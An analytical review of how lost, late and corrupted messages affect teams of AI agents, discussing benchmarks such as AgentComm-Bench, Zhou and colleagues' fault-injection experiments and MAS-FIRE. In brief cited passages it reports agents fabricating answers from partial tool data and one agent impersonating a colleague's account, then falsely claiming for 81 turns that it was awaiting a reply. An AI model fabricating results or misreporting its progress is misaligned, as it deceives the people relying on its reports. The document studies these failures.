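Misreading silence, however, does not depend on selfishness. Suppose copy A writes to copy B, "I'm going to delete the old test files unless you object." A hears nothing for ten seconds and deletes them, while B's objection is still on its way. A has made the same error as the agent that mistook late retaliation for patience, even though A and B want the same outcome.

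A late reply can also be mistaken for an answer to a later message. A asks B to review files 7 to 12, then asks B to take files 1 to 6 instead. B's "yes" to the first request arrives just after A has sent the second. A takes it as agreement to the new plan and starts on file 7, where B is already working. If the agents label each reply with the message it answers, A can tell that B has agreed only to the old plan.

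To interpret silence from B, A has to know how long a reply could take. If messages take 5 seconds each way and B works in 10-second turns, B may need up to 10 seconds to finish its current turn and another 10 to read the message and answer. A reply could therefore take 30 seconds, and until then A cannot infer anything from B's silence. If the delay has no upper limit, or messages can get lost, A cannot be certain that B didn't reply, however long it waits.

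Game theorists use the same idea to preserve cooperation between self-interested players. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) study infinitely repeated games in which players learn late what the others did. In the simplest case, all news arrives within K rounds and is labeled with the round it concerns. The players split the rounds into K + 1 interleaved sequences and treat each as a separate game. If K is 5, their choice in round 12 depends only on rounds 0 and 6, and all news of those rounds has arrived by then. Players who care enough about future rewards can then sustain any outcome that they could reliably sustain without the delay. They have to be patient because a defection in round 6 goes unpunished until round 12.

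Language models may be bad at applying such a rule by themselves, since it requires them to keep track of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested pairs of negotiating agents under real deadlines and found that they often failed to account for elapsed time. The software around the model could enforce the waiting time instead.

Later experiments studied delay among agents with common goals, but the delay came from the models' thinking time, not from the channel. *ROAR* (2026) tested agents in multiplayer shooting games. All the models performed worse on average when the game kept running while they decided, and cooperative tasks were especially sensitive to late decisions. For instance, a target might have moved by the time an agent fired.

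In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), teams of agents generally succeeded less often when the game kept running during model calls, which typically took around 20 seconds each. That is as long as the longest delay Nishimoto and colleagues injected, so agents like these would be acting on stale information even over a perfect channel. Larger teams also exchanged more messages and made more model calls, and often came close to the 40-minute time limit.

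## Lost, late and stale messages in a navigation and search benchmark

In the shooting and Minecraft games, agents acted on old information because their models took time to respond. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) uses simple scripted agents instead of language models, so only the channel can make a message late. Each run takes a few milliseconds, which made it practical to test six impairments at many strengths. The agents all run the same program, so they are copies in the sense used here, but a coordinator tells them where to go and they cannot organize themselves.

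### Four agents on a grid

Each task has four agents on a grid of 20 × 20 cells. In the navigation task, the coordinator has a list of three cells, called waypoints, for each agent to visit in order. At every step, the coordinator sends each agent its current waypoint, and the agent moves toward it. An agent that never receives a message walks at random. An agent reaches a waypoint when it is on that cell or directly next to it. The team's score is the share of its 12 waypoints that it reaches within 50 steps.

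In the search task, the grid contains 20 hidden targets, and the coordinator sends each agent through four zones. An agent finds a target only by standing on its cell. The score is recall, the share of targets the team finds.

The perception task has no coordinator. The grid contains 30 objects, each agent looks at one quarter of it, and the agents exchange maps of what they have seen. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that exist) with recall:

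F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Bansal and Gangwani ran every task with one impairment at a time, at 11 evenly spaced severity levels from zero to the maximum. Each condition had 30 runs, called episodes. The table gives the navigation scores at maximum severity for agents that receive one copy of each message. Without impairment, these agents reach 96.7% of their waypoints.

| Impairment | Range | Effect | Waypoints reached at the maximum |
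|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0–500 ms | Every message arrives late by a fixed time | 65.8% |
| Asynchronous updates | 0–10 steps | Each agent's information is out of date by a random number of steps | 52.2% |
| Conflicting evidence | 0–40% | Part of what each agent observes is false | about 49% |
| Packet loss | 0–80% | The channel drops each message with this probability | 10.0% |
| Bandwidth collapse | 0–100% | The channel loses this share of its capacity | 3.6% |
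| Stale memory | 0–20 steps | Agents do not refresh what they know for this long | 2.5% |

(The paper's text does not give the score for conflicting evidence, but its average over the six impairments implies a value of about 49%.)

"Packet loss" here means the loss of whole messages, as in Li and Du's simulation. The 80% loss rate is far above the 5% to 30% that Bansal and Gangwani cite for wireless links between robots.

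### How much each impairment costs

To compare tasks with different scores, Bansal and Gangwani use the normalized performance drop (NPD), the share of the clean score that an impairment removes. If P(0) is the average score over a clean channel and P(σ) the average at severity σ, then

NPD = (P(0) − P(σ)) / P(0) × 100%

For navigation at 80% loss, this is (96.7 − 10.0) / 96.7, or 89.7%. For latency it is 31.9%, and for stale memory 97.4%.

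Latency does the least damage because an instruction still arrives at every step, though it is outdated. The maximum delay of 500 milliseconds corresponds to 10 to 15 steps, so an agent waits at least ten steps for its first waypoint and at least ten more for each later one. Three waits take up at least 30 of the 50 steps, and the agents reach about two of their three waypoints on average. Language-model agents with ten-second turns would fall equally far behind with a delay of around two minutes.

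Asynchronous updates do more harm than latency, although the information is at most 10 steps old. This may be because the age keeps changing. If an agent receives its new waypoint and then an older message with the previous one, it turns back.

When bandwidth collapses completely, no message gets through and agents score 3.6%, the same as when they never communicate. The 2.5% score for stale memory is not meaningfully lower. The two scores amount to 13 and 9 of the 360 waypoints in each condition (four agents, three waypoints and 30 episodes).

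NPD can be misleading when a task gains little from communication. In search, the coordinator's messages raise recall only from 20.7% to 26.8%. Losing that entire gain would give an NPD of 22.8%, which looks small compared with the navigation figures. Any higher NPD in search means the team does worse with the messages than without them. With stale memory the NPD is 67.7%, which puts recall at about 8.7%, less than half of what agents find by wandering at random.

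Dividing the loss by the benefit of communication is more informative, as in the earlier example where a lossy channel removed 4 points of an 8-point benefit. For stale memory, the loss is 101% of the benefit in navigation and almost 300% in search.

### False content on a shared map

Perception had an NPD of zero under latency, loss, bandwidth collapse and asynchronous updates. Agents that never exchange a message also score 95.8, the same as agents with a perfect channel, so this result is not evidence of robust communication. Bansal and Gangwani acknowledge that each agent already reliably detects the objects in its own quarter.

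False content from stale memory or conflicting evidence lowers F1 from 95.8 to 14.0. The agents combine their maps by taking the highest value for each cell, so an object that appears in any one map also appears in the combined map. A false detection therefore stays on the map permanently, whereas a missing map adds nothing and does no harm.

The score of 14.0 suggests that the false detections filled the entire grid. If an agent reports an object in every one of the 400 cells and 30 of them contain one, its recall is 100% and its precision 7.5%, so

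F1 = 2 · 0.075 · 1 / 1.075 = 0.140

The score is also 14.0 whether the memory is 4, 8, 12 or 20 steps old. Maps that were only out of date should get worse with age and should not show objects everywhere. In this task, "stale memory" therefore seems to insert false information rather than old information.

The condition is equally hard to interpret in the other two tasks. In navigation, agents that held on to their first waypoint for too long would still reach it, and the team would score about 33%, but it scored 2.5%. Bansal and Gangwani attribute this to agents losing their assignments and walking at random, and report that the score drops abruptly once the memory is 8 steps old. But in the search task, random walkers find 20.7% of the targets, and these agents found 8.7%. If the targets are spread evenly, the team visited only about 35 different cells in 50 steps, as if each agent had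 walked a short way and stayed there. The latency results are better evidence about stale information because the cause of the delay is clear there.

Bansal and Gangwani suggest giving agents a "circuit breaker" that stops them from using messages when the channel gets bad. This would have helped the perception team, which had a good map of its own, but it would not help in navigation, where an agent that ignores its messages has no other information to guide it.

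### Sending everything twice

The benchmark compares five ways of communicating. The agents can send nothing, send full messages, send compressed messages, or send only when a message contains enough information. The fifth is Bansal and Gangwani's own method, ResilientComm, which sends two copies of each message and gives older messages less weight.

Full, compressed and selective sending score the same in navigation and search because of how the coordinator writes its messages. It sends a list of 400 numbers, one per cell, with a 1 for the waypoint and a 0 for every other cell. The agent goes to the cell with the highest number. Compression rounds the numbers, but the 1 remains the highest. Selective sending transmits a message only if its numbers add up to more than 0.5, and they always add up to 1, so it transmits every message. The benchmark therefore tests sending one copy of each message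 against sending two, and cannot show whether compression or selective sending helps on a bad link.

If losses are independent, the second copy cuts an 80% loss to 0.8², or 64%, and a 40% loss to 16%. The navigation scores improve accordingly:

| | No loss | 40% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 96.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Two copies | 96.7% | 86.1% | 21.9% |

The gain is much larger at 40% loss than at 80%. It also depends on losses being independent. At 40% loss, it shrinks from 31 to 10 points if losses come in bursts, because one burst can wipe out both copies of a message.

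The second copy doubles the traffic, so Bansal and Gangwani also compared the methods with equal bandwidth. To fit two copies into the bandwidth of one, they cut each list from 400 numbers to 200, which makes about half of the grid impossible to name. Even when no messages were lost, the score fell to 34.2%. They conclude that redundancy needs enough bandwidth for complete messages. However, this trade-off between redundancy and completeness comes from the way they shortened the list. Compression reduces a message to an eighth of its size and loses nothing in this task, so two compressed copies would need only a quarter of the bandwidth of one full message.

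### Weighting messages by age

The second part of ResilientComm deals with late messages. If message i is τᵢ steps old, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−λτᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−λτⱼ)

where the sum covers all messages that the agent is combining, and λ, set to 0.3, determines how quickly old messages lose influence. Suppose one message is 1 step old and another is 5. The newer one counts e^(0.3 · 4), or 3.3 times as much, so the weights are 77% and 23%.

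According to the description, the sender puts a time stamp on each message, and the receiver subtracts it from its own step count to get the message's age. The weights are right only if the senders' clocks agree with each other. If the clock of the agent that sent the older message runs 4 steps ahead, its message also seems to be 1 step old, and both messages get a weight of 50%. An error in the receiver's own clock doesn't affect the weights, because it changes every age by the same amount and cancels out of the formula.

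The paper's pseudocode instead sets a message's age to zero when it arrives and adds one for each step without a new message. This version needs no common clock and can detect when messages stop arriving, but it can't detect latency, because a message that spent 12 steps in transit counts as new.

Neither version has any measured benefit in this benchmark. Navigation does not use the weights, since each agent goes to the cell with the highest number. In perception, Bansal and Gangwani varied λ from 0 to 2 under stale memory, and the score stayed at 14.0. All of ResilientComm's measured advantage could come from the second copy.

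A message's age is also only a rough guide to whether it is still useful. "I have finished file 4" may stay true for hours, while "I am working on file 4" may be wrong after a minute. *CoDe*, a training method for agents with delayed channels, addresses this by teaching agents to send a summary of what they intend to do, which remains useful for longer than a report of their current state. Receivers consider both this intent and the age of the message.

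### Agents that forget their target

At 80% loss, one message in five arrives. The coordinator repeats the current waypoint at every step, so an agent should receive it within five steps on average and could then walk there without further messages. A score of 10.0% is therefore surprisingly low.

A rough calculation shows how low. If the starting points and waypoints are random, an agent needs about 12 steps to reach each waypoint, or 37 for all three. At 80% loss, it would wait about 4 extra steps for each, for a total of 49 of the available 50. An agent that remembered its target would therefore nearly always reach the first waypoint, usually the second, and the third about half the time, for a score of around 80%.

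An agent that forgets its target whenever a message fails to arrive does much worse. It walks in the right direction for only 10 of its 50 steps (20%) and at random for the other 40. Ten steps are often too few to reach even the first waypoint. The reported 10.0% fits this agent far better.

Bansal and Gangwani do not say what their ordinary agents do after a lost message. They say that ResilientComm falls back on the last message it received, but its scores suggest that it also forgets earlier messages. At 40% loss, sending two copies of each message reduces the loss to 16%, so an agent with a memory would wait an average of only 0.2 extra steps for each waypoint. That should lower its score by less than one percentage point, but the reported drop is more than ten. The navigation results under packet loss therefore probably measure how agents without a memory perform. Runs are short, so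 anyone with the code could check this in minutes by making the agents keep their last target.

Control engineers have long faced the same choice when a command to a machine is lost. The machine can act as if the command were zero ("to zero") or repeat the previous command ("to hold"). According to *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015), earlier research found neither strategy better in general. Holding works well while the old command is still right. But if the coordinator cancels an assignment and that message is lost, an agent that keeps working on the assignment does worse than one that drops it.

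A control system can tolerate heavy message loss if commands are frequent. In *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019), a wireless controller that issued a new command every 20 milliseconds could keep a pendulum balanced upright even with 75% of the messages missing. A pendulum is an easy case in one respect, because the controller calculates each command from the pendulum's current state, so one good command can correct the effect of several missing ones.

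Agents can also learn to cope with lost messages. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), a speaker tells a listener which target to approach, and the channel replaces 25% of the messages with zeros. The listener still learned to do the task well. It could observe its own speed and direction, so it may have used its movement as a kind of memory, continuing in the same direction when a message was missing. Listeners trained with missing messages coped with loss much better than listeners trained without it.

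Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*, gave each agent an explicit memory of the latest message from every teammate. The agent uses that message until a newer one arrives or a time limit passes. A sender stays silent unless its message has changed noticeably or the time limit is near. The agents share one set of trained weights, so they too are copies. In tests that included battles in the video game StarCraft, they kept winning often over an extremely lossy channel, while the win rates of other methods fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agents to send messages that change slowly and to prefer their chosen action by a clear margin. Both make an old message safer to use, so memory was not the only difference between the methods. Some trained robots similarly fall back on an earlier plan when messages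 stop.

By default, language-model agents still have the last message when a new one is lost, because messages stay in their context. If a coordinator told such an agent its waypoint at every step, losing four out of five messages would probably make little difference until the software shortened the context. The risk for these agents is that they continue with an assignment that someone has since withdrawn. *AgentComm-Bench* does not test this, because its coordinator never withdraws a waypoint before the agent reaches it.

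### Dependence on the coordinator

Forgetting does so much harm here because the agents have no other source of information about their task. The coordinator reveals one waypoint at a time, so each agent needs the channel three times per episode even with a perfect memory. The coordinator could instead send all three waypoints in the first message and repeat the list. At 80% loss, an agent has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of having received nothing after 10 steps, and about a 1% chance after 20. Once an agent has the list, it could finish its work even if the channel failed completely. Stone and Veloso's locker-room agreement has the same advantage.

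The coordinator also has an easier job than it would in practice. To send the right waypoint, it has to know when an agent has reached the previous one, and the simulation seems to provide this information directly. If agents had to report their arrival over the same channel, two messages could be lost for each waypoint, the report and the next assignment.

A group of copies without a coordinator might do better or worse on the same link. If their prompts listed all 12 waypoints, the copies could divide them by a fixed rule and would need no messages, but if they had to negotiate the division, several messages would have to arrive in both directions before any copy could start. The drop from 96.7% to 10.0% is therefore specific to a team that must fetch each instruction through the channel and probably does not retain it. Language-model agents could also try asking the coordinator to repeat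 a message, noticing that it has stopped sending, or asking a teammate, which scripted agents cannot do.

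## Lost and corrupted messages in office, web and coding tasks

Zhou and colleagues injected message faults into teams of language-model agents doing realistic jobs. The agents could in principle ask for a missing message or look up the information again, but most of the teams failed, largely because their fixed workflows gave them little chance to do either.

The jobs were 100 tasks from five domains. Three domains belong to WebArena, a set of simulated websites: an online shop (Shopping), the administration pages of a shop (Admin) and a discussion forum (Reddit). The fourth is SWE-bench, in which agents fix real problems in code repositories, and the fifth is TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks with many steps. Zhou and colleagues built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents:

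- In the sequential workflow, a Planner sends a request to a Worker, which uses tools and collects evidence. The Worker passes the evidence to a Verifier, and a Decision agent then settles the result.
- In the hierarchical workflow, one Supervisor replaces the other three roles. It gives the Worker the task, receives the evidence and decides.
- The flat workflow is the sequential one with an extra branch, which takes the Worker's evidence straight to the Decision agent.

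All agents in a run use the same model (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B), so they count as copies here, but their roles and routes are fixed. The experiment therefore tests how a pipeline of specialized copies copes with a broken link, not how copies would reorganize if they were free to.

### Where the faults enter

Zhou and colleagues did not interfere with the message that gives the team its task, because without it the team might not start. They interfered at three later points: the request with the Worker's instructions, the observation that a tool or website returns, and the handoff of the finished evidence. If copy A asks copy B to review file 7, these are A's request, the text B gets when it opens file 7, and B's finished review.

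The main experiment introduced six faults. One was the loss of the request. The other five affected the handoff: the evidence could be lost, miss its deadline, or arrive outdated, altered or incomplete. Each task ran three times for every combination of workflow, model and condition, including a no-fault condition, for a total of 18,900 planned runs. The planned fault took effect in 15,882 of them. Another 5,400 runs were planned with the observation lost or altered.

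Every faulted run has a clean counterpart with the same task, workflow, model and repetition number. This makes it possible to leave out tasks that the team could not do anyway. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting measure clean-conditional loss:

L = (faulted runs that fail although their clean counterpart succeeded) / (faulted runs whose clean counterpart succeeded)

If a team succeeds at six of ten tasks without a fault, then fails three of those six with a fault, L is 50%. The other four tasks do not count. L also includes failures the fault did not cause, because language models vary from run to run and a team may fail a task on the second attempt even if nothing interferes. Comparing pairs of runs without faults would show how much of L comes from this variation.

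In workflows that depend on evidence, a team may have to give a correct answer and also have received the expected evidence to support it. A team that answers correctly from incomplete evidence can therefore be scored as failing.

### The flat workflow's spare copy

Across all faulted runs, the teams failed 80.2% of the time. The failure rate was 47.0% in the flat workflow, 96.7% in the sequential one and 96.8% in the hierarchical one. The overall rate is the average of these three, so it depends heavily on which workflows Zhou and colleagues chose.

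Clean-conditional loss followed the same pattern. It was 96.5% to 97.2% for the sequential and hierarchical workflows and 36.8% to 61.6% for the flat one, depending on the model.

The flat workflow's lead comes from its extra branch. The branch leaves the Worker after the evidence is complete, and it carries a copy from before the interceptor acts. A fault at the handoff therefore damages only the evidence on its way to the Verifier, while the Decision agent still gets an intact version. If the request or the observation goes missing earlier, the Worker has no good evidence to send down either branch. Matched comparisons show how sharp this divide is:

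| Fault | Gap in success between flat and sequential |
|---|---|
| Lost request | at most 0.5 points |
| Lost observation | at most 0.7 points |
| Altered observation | at most 0.3 points |
| Lost evidence | 66.5 points |
| Altered evidence | 42.3 points |

When the evidence got lost, switching from the sequential to the flat workflow turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures.

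Part of this gain comes from the experiment's design. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affect the only message for which the flat workflow has a spare, and the interceptor never interferes with the spare. The flat workflow leads by almost 50 points in the main experiment, but by about 22 points on average across the five conditions in the table.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) discusses a general form of this problem, which the paper credits to Ao and colleagues. If two team designs differ in the information their agents receive, an experimenter cannot tell whether a better result comes from the design or from the extra information. In the flat workflow, the Decision agent receives one more message than in the sequential workflow, and under a fault that message is often the only good one. A fairer test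 would let the fault affect either branch. If each branch independently lost its message in 30% of runs, the Decision agent would miss the evidence in 9% of runs.

That calculation does not hold if both branches cross the same link, because a partition would cut both. The spare copy protects against a partition only if it travels by a different route, such as a shared file on a third machine.

The hierarchical workflow did no better than the sequential one because it, too, has a single path for the evidence. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They found hierarchical teams the most resilient, with performance falling by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. But the faults they tested were mistakes they inserted into an agent's responses, and their hierarchical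 teams include two agents that can correct each other by writing back and forth. The 2024 version of the paper also uses "flat" differently, to mean that all communication between agents is two-way. A recommendation for "flat" or "hierarchical" teams therefore means little without a diagram of who can write to whom.

### Looking a second time

The Admin tasks show how some teams recovered lost information. The table gives the teams' success after each kind of loss, counting only tasks that the same team completed in its clean run. It omits the hierarchical results, which resemble the sequential ones.

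| Model | Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| | Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| | Flat | 75.0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |
| | Flat | 55.1% | 34.7% | 100% |

On the administration pages, agents repeatedly call a tool and read the result, so if one result disappears, a later one may contain the same information. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 DeepSeek V4 Flash runs that had lost an observation in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. In 82 runs, a table reached the team after the fault, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which no later table arrived failed.

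These groups are not random samples, and a run that was already going badly might have ended before fetching another table. Still, a team without the table has little to base its answer on, so it would be surprising if many of the 28 had succeeded.

Losing the finished evidence is different because the loop is over by then. None of the 110 matching runs with that fault succeeded. No agent in those runs made another tool call, even though the information was still on the website and the Worker had just read it.

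The traces do not show that the successful agents noticed the loss and asked again. Those agents may have received a second table only because their loop was still running. In the Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany tasks, no team recovered from a lost request or observation, and Zhou and colleagues found no later step in which an agent fetched the missing information.

The workflows explain much of this. In the sequential workflow, messages run one way, so a Verifier that receives nothing cannot ask the Worker for the evidence. In the hierarchical workflow, the Supervisor has a link to its Worker, but as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the Supervisor delegates once and the Worker returns evidence once, with no second request. The near-total failure of these two workflows is therefore a result about pipelines. Two copies with an open message board could at least tell each other that a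 report had not arrived.

*MASIF* (2026) examines how teams of language-model agents handle mistakes that arise naturally during a run, without injected faults. The agent that made the mistake corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. An orchestrating agent stepped in 9.8% of the time, and another ordinary agent made up for the mistake only 1.4% of the time. Agents seem to repair far more of their own mistakes than each other's, though their own mistakes are also easier for them to notice.

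An agent must also suspect that its message may not have reached the right person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns, until the run ended, that it was still waiting for a reply, although it had a working channel and plenty of time to ask again.

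### Why a different model recovers so little

Zhou and colleagues also compared two ways of recovering failed runs, using 1,408 combinations of task, fault and repetition for which they knew the outcome with every workflow and every model. Switching to the flat workflow with the same model recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model with the same workflow recovered 0.2% to 4.5%.

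A missing message limits every model in the same way. If the Worker read a table with two book titles and the table never reaches the Verifier, the Verifier cannot work out the titles by reasoning, but the extra branch delivers them. The two changes also rescued almost entirely different runs, with at most 4.7% of all recovered failures recovered by both.

The model matters more once the information is available by some route. Clean-conditional loss varied by almost 25 points between the three models under the flat workflow, but by less than one point under the other two.

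The comparison supports only a limited conclusion. It shows that delivering a spare copy of the evidence helps more than replacing the agent that waits for it, which is unsurprising because the experiment protects the spare. It also covers only three models, which ran on different providers and servers, so differences between them may not come from the models themselves. A model that is much better at detecting gaps might do more, if its workflow lets it act on them.

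### Messages that arrive incomplete

A copy that receives most of a message may carry on as usual. Zhou and colleagues count a failure as silent if the workflow continues after the fault without an immediate rejection or stop, and the task fails later. They had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, roughly two thirds of the total, and 1,722 of these, or 20.7%, were silent. The share depends almost entirely on the type of fault:

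| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated version | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence | 0% |
| Missed deadline | 0% |

Incomplete evidence alone accounts for 69.6% of all the silent failures.

In one Reddit run, the evidence that reached the Verifier was missing three required fields. The message was otherwise well formed, and the Verifier accepted it. The team's final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the task rules required the Verifier to reject such evidence. This matters to users who rely on the Verifier, since it would presumably also have accepted incomplete evidence for a wrong answer.

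The scoring also helps explain why the harm varies so much between domains. In the flat workflow, altered evidence led to failure in 99.6% of Shopping runs but only 3.1% of SWE-bench runs, while incomplete evidence led to failure in 53.0% of Shopping runs and 100% of SWE-bench runs. In Shopping, the agents may already have taken the right action on the website before the fault occurs, so the damaged evidence affects only the final acceptance, and some runs scored as failures may have completed the task.

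On SWE-bench, the flat workflow never succeeded when part of the evidence disappeared, but it succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of matched runs, depending on the model, when all of it did. This is puzzling because the extra branch delivers a complete copy in both cases. The Decision agent may have trusted a Verifier that had approved the incomplete version, or the scoring may count that approval as a failure whatever the Decision agent does next. Telling these explanations apart would require scoring the repaired code and the evidence separately.

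The extra branch removed most of the visible failures but few of the silent ones. In runs with complete records, the failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential workflow to 32.1% in the flat one, while the rate of silent failures barely changed, from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Silent failures made up about half of the remaining failures in the flat workflow.

Similar behavior appears when agents receive incomplete data from tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents tend to admit failure when a tool refuses access, but often invent an answer when it returns partial data that looks plausible. Agents that repeated the faulty call three times or more made up an answer in 7.0% of cases and reported failure in 82.2%. Most agents that made up an answer had never repeated the call. Agents that repeat a call have usually noticed that something is wrong, so the repetition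 itself may not be what leads them to report failure.

The same problem occurs without injected faults when one agent hands unfinished work to another. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over an interrupted task, including cases in which both agents run the same Qwen model. Sometimes the first agent's note described the work in general terms but left out the exact test command the next edit depended on. In other cases, the second agent trusted the first one's interpretation and continued in an unproductive direction without rechecking the code.

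The information needed to catch such errors is often available. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, again without injected faults. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model (Claude) annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Agents often give wrong answers even after being warned that a value looks wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on tool responses that violated an invariant, a property that every correct response must have. After a warning that included evidence of the violation, agents still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0%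 to 59% between models. The same prompt without evidence of the violation had no effect. The only approach that worked reliably across models was to have the software around the agent withhold the bad value.

### Resending, checking and reading back

Zhou and colleagues put similar protections into the software around their teams and tested them in 1,098 further runs. One set, for actions, resends messages that did not arrive and suppresses duplicates so that the receiving agent does not carry out the same action twice. The other, for evidence, checks whether the evidence has the content the task calls for and, if not, fetches it again from the source.

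| Fault | Success without protection | Protection that helps | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Resending | 100% |
| Duplicated message | 0% | Duplicate suppression | 100% |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | Evidence check and fresh evidence | 100% |
| Altered identity in the evidence | 50.0% | Evidence check and fresh evidence | 100% |
| Outdated version | 100% | None needed | 100% |

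Both sets of protections are needed. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, the protections for actions recovered 67.9% and the protections for evidence recovered the remaining 32.1%, and no failure was recoverable by both. Resending doesn't fix incomplete evidence because the message was delivered, and an evidence check has nothing to examine if the Worker never received its instructions.

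The perfect scores come from a small test. The percentages are consistent with 36 runs per fault, split evenly between the sequential and flat workflows. In the flat workflow, the teams completed every task despite the evidence faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The check removed these errors, but the success rate didn't reflect the improvement because it was already 100%.

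The protection that Zhou and colleagues built fetches fresh evidence by reading the current state. It leaves the completed action alone, because redoing it could repeat a payment. If the confirmation of a payment arrived without the amount, for example, the protection would open the account record and copy the amount from there.

A version that reads back only after a failed check adds no overhead when the channel works. It made two fewer web requests per clean run than a version that always reads back. Based on the published percentages, requests fell from 13 to 11 in the sequential workflow and from 15 to 13 in the flat one. The success rate and number of model calls were the same.

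On the Reddit tasks, the check and the fresh evidence raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was incomplete, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when its content was altered. Teams without any fault also scored 77.8%, so the protection recovered the entire measured loss.

All of this depends on having a clean route left. Zhou and colleagues tested how far the protections reach by exposing more and more of the routes to the same corruption, with 18 runs per cell:

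| What the corruption reaches | Sequential, without → with protection | Flat, without → with protection |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 0 → 18 successes | 18 → 18 |
| The handoff and all later deliveries of fresh evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the middle row, the check still catches the bad evidence, but the replacement is just as bad. The flat workflow still succeeds because its extra branch remains clean. Once the corruption reaches that branch too, no workflow succeeds. The actions on the website succeeded in all of these conditions, and the failures occurred because the team lacked trustworthy evidence of those actions.

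The bottom row applies to two copies connected by a single bad link. If the link drops only some messages, resending or waiting for it to recover works. But if the link alters everything that crosses it, A can get reliable information only from a source other than B, for instance by opening file 7 itself.

The check also requires someone to know in advance what complete evidence looks like. Software can verify that a report covers files 7 to 12, so it would catch a message that covers only 9 to 12, but it cannot check the quality of the file 8 review in the same way. Zhou and colleagues' tasks suit such checks because, unlike many of the jobs people give to agents, they specify which evidence a result must rest on.

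### Linear and iterative teams

Jia, Deng and colleagues used their *MAS-FIRE* framework to inject faults into three existing systems running GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles. Camel pairs a user role with an assistant role, here for shopping on a simulated website. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and, unlike Zhou and colleagues' workflows, which only pass evidence forward, has a Judge agent that sends faulty answers back for revision. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves after one is injected, which is close to 1 − L in Zhou and colleagues' notation.

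The faults that the framework injected into messages between agents did little damage. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when the injector duplicated messages, sent them back to their sender or delivered them to agents they did not concern. Its software filters out duplicates and passes each agent only messages from relevant roles. This fits the protection experiment, in which duplicates ruined every task until the software suppressed them. But all three faults only give agents extra messages, so the conclusion that communication faults are the least destructive kind does not extend to a channel that drops or delays messages. Jia and colleagues could inject these faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two systems have no separate communication module.

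The paper's best-known claim is that iterative designs neutralize over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. The evidence for it concerns plans, roles and instructions:

| Fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (iterative) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles in one agent's prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague task instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |

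A loop that checks answers and sends them back plausibly helps with a bad plan. But the two systems also did different tasks. One wrote short programs and the other read tables, so the difference in results could come from either the loop or the task. Testing both designs on the same tasks would help separate the two effects.

Some of the other faults are more like a corrupted channel, because the injector rewrites an agent's output before the next agent reads it. When the injector removed essential information, Camel kept about 67% of its successes and MetaGPT kept more than 90%. Both systems pass information in sequence, but MetaGPT also stores all messages in a shared pool, where an agent that receives an incomplete message can find the missing part. The Decision agent in Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow can similarly use the second branch, but MetaGPT's agents have to find the information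 themselves.

When the injector instead replaced true statements with plausible false ones, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. That 22-point gap is far larger than the few percent of failures that Zhou and colleagues recovered by switching models. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5 compared what it received with the original task description, which was still in the pool. A stronger model can thus help against a corrupted message if it has correct information to check the message against.

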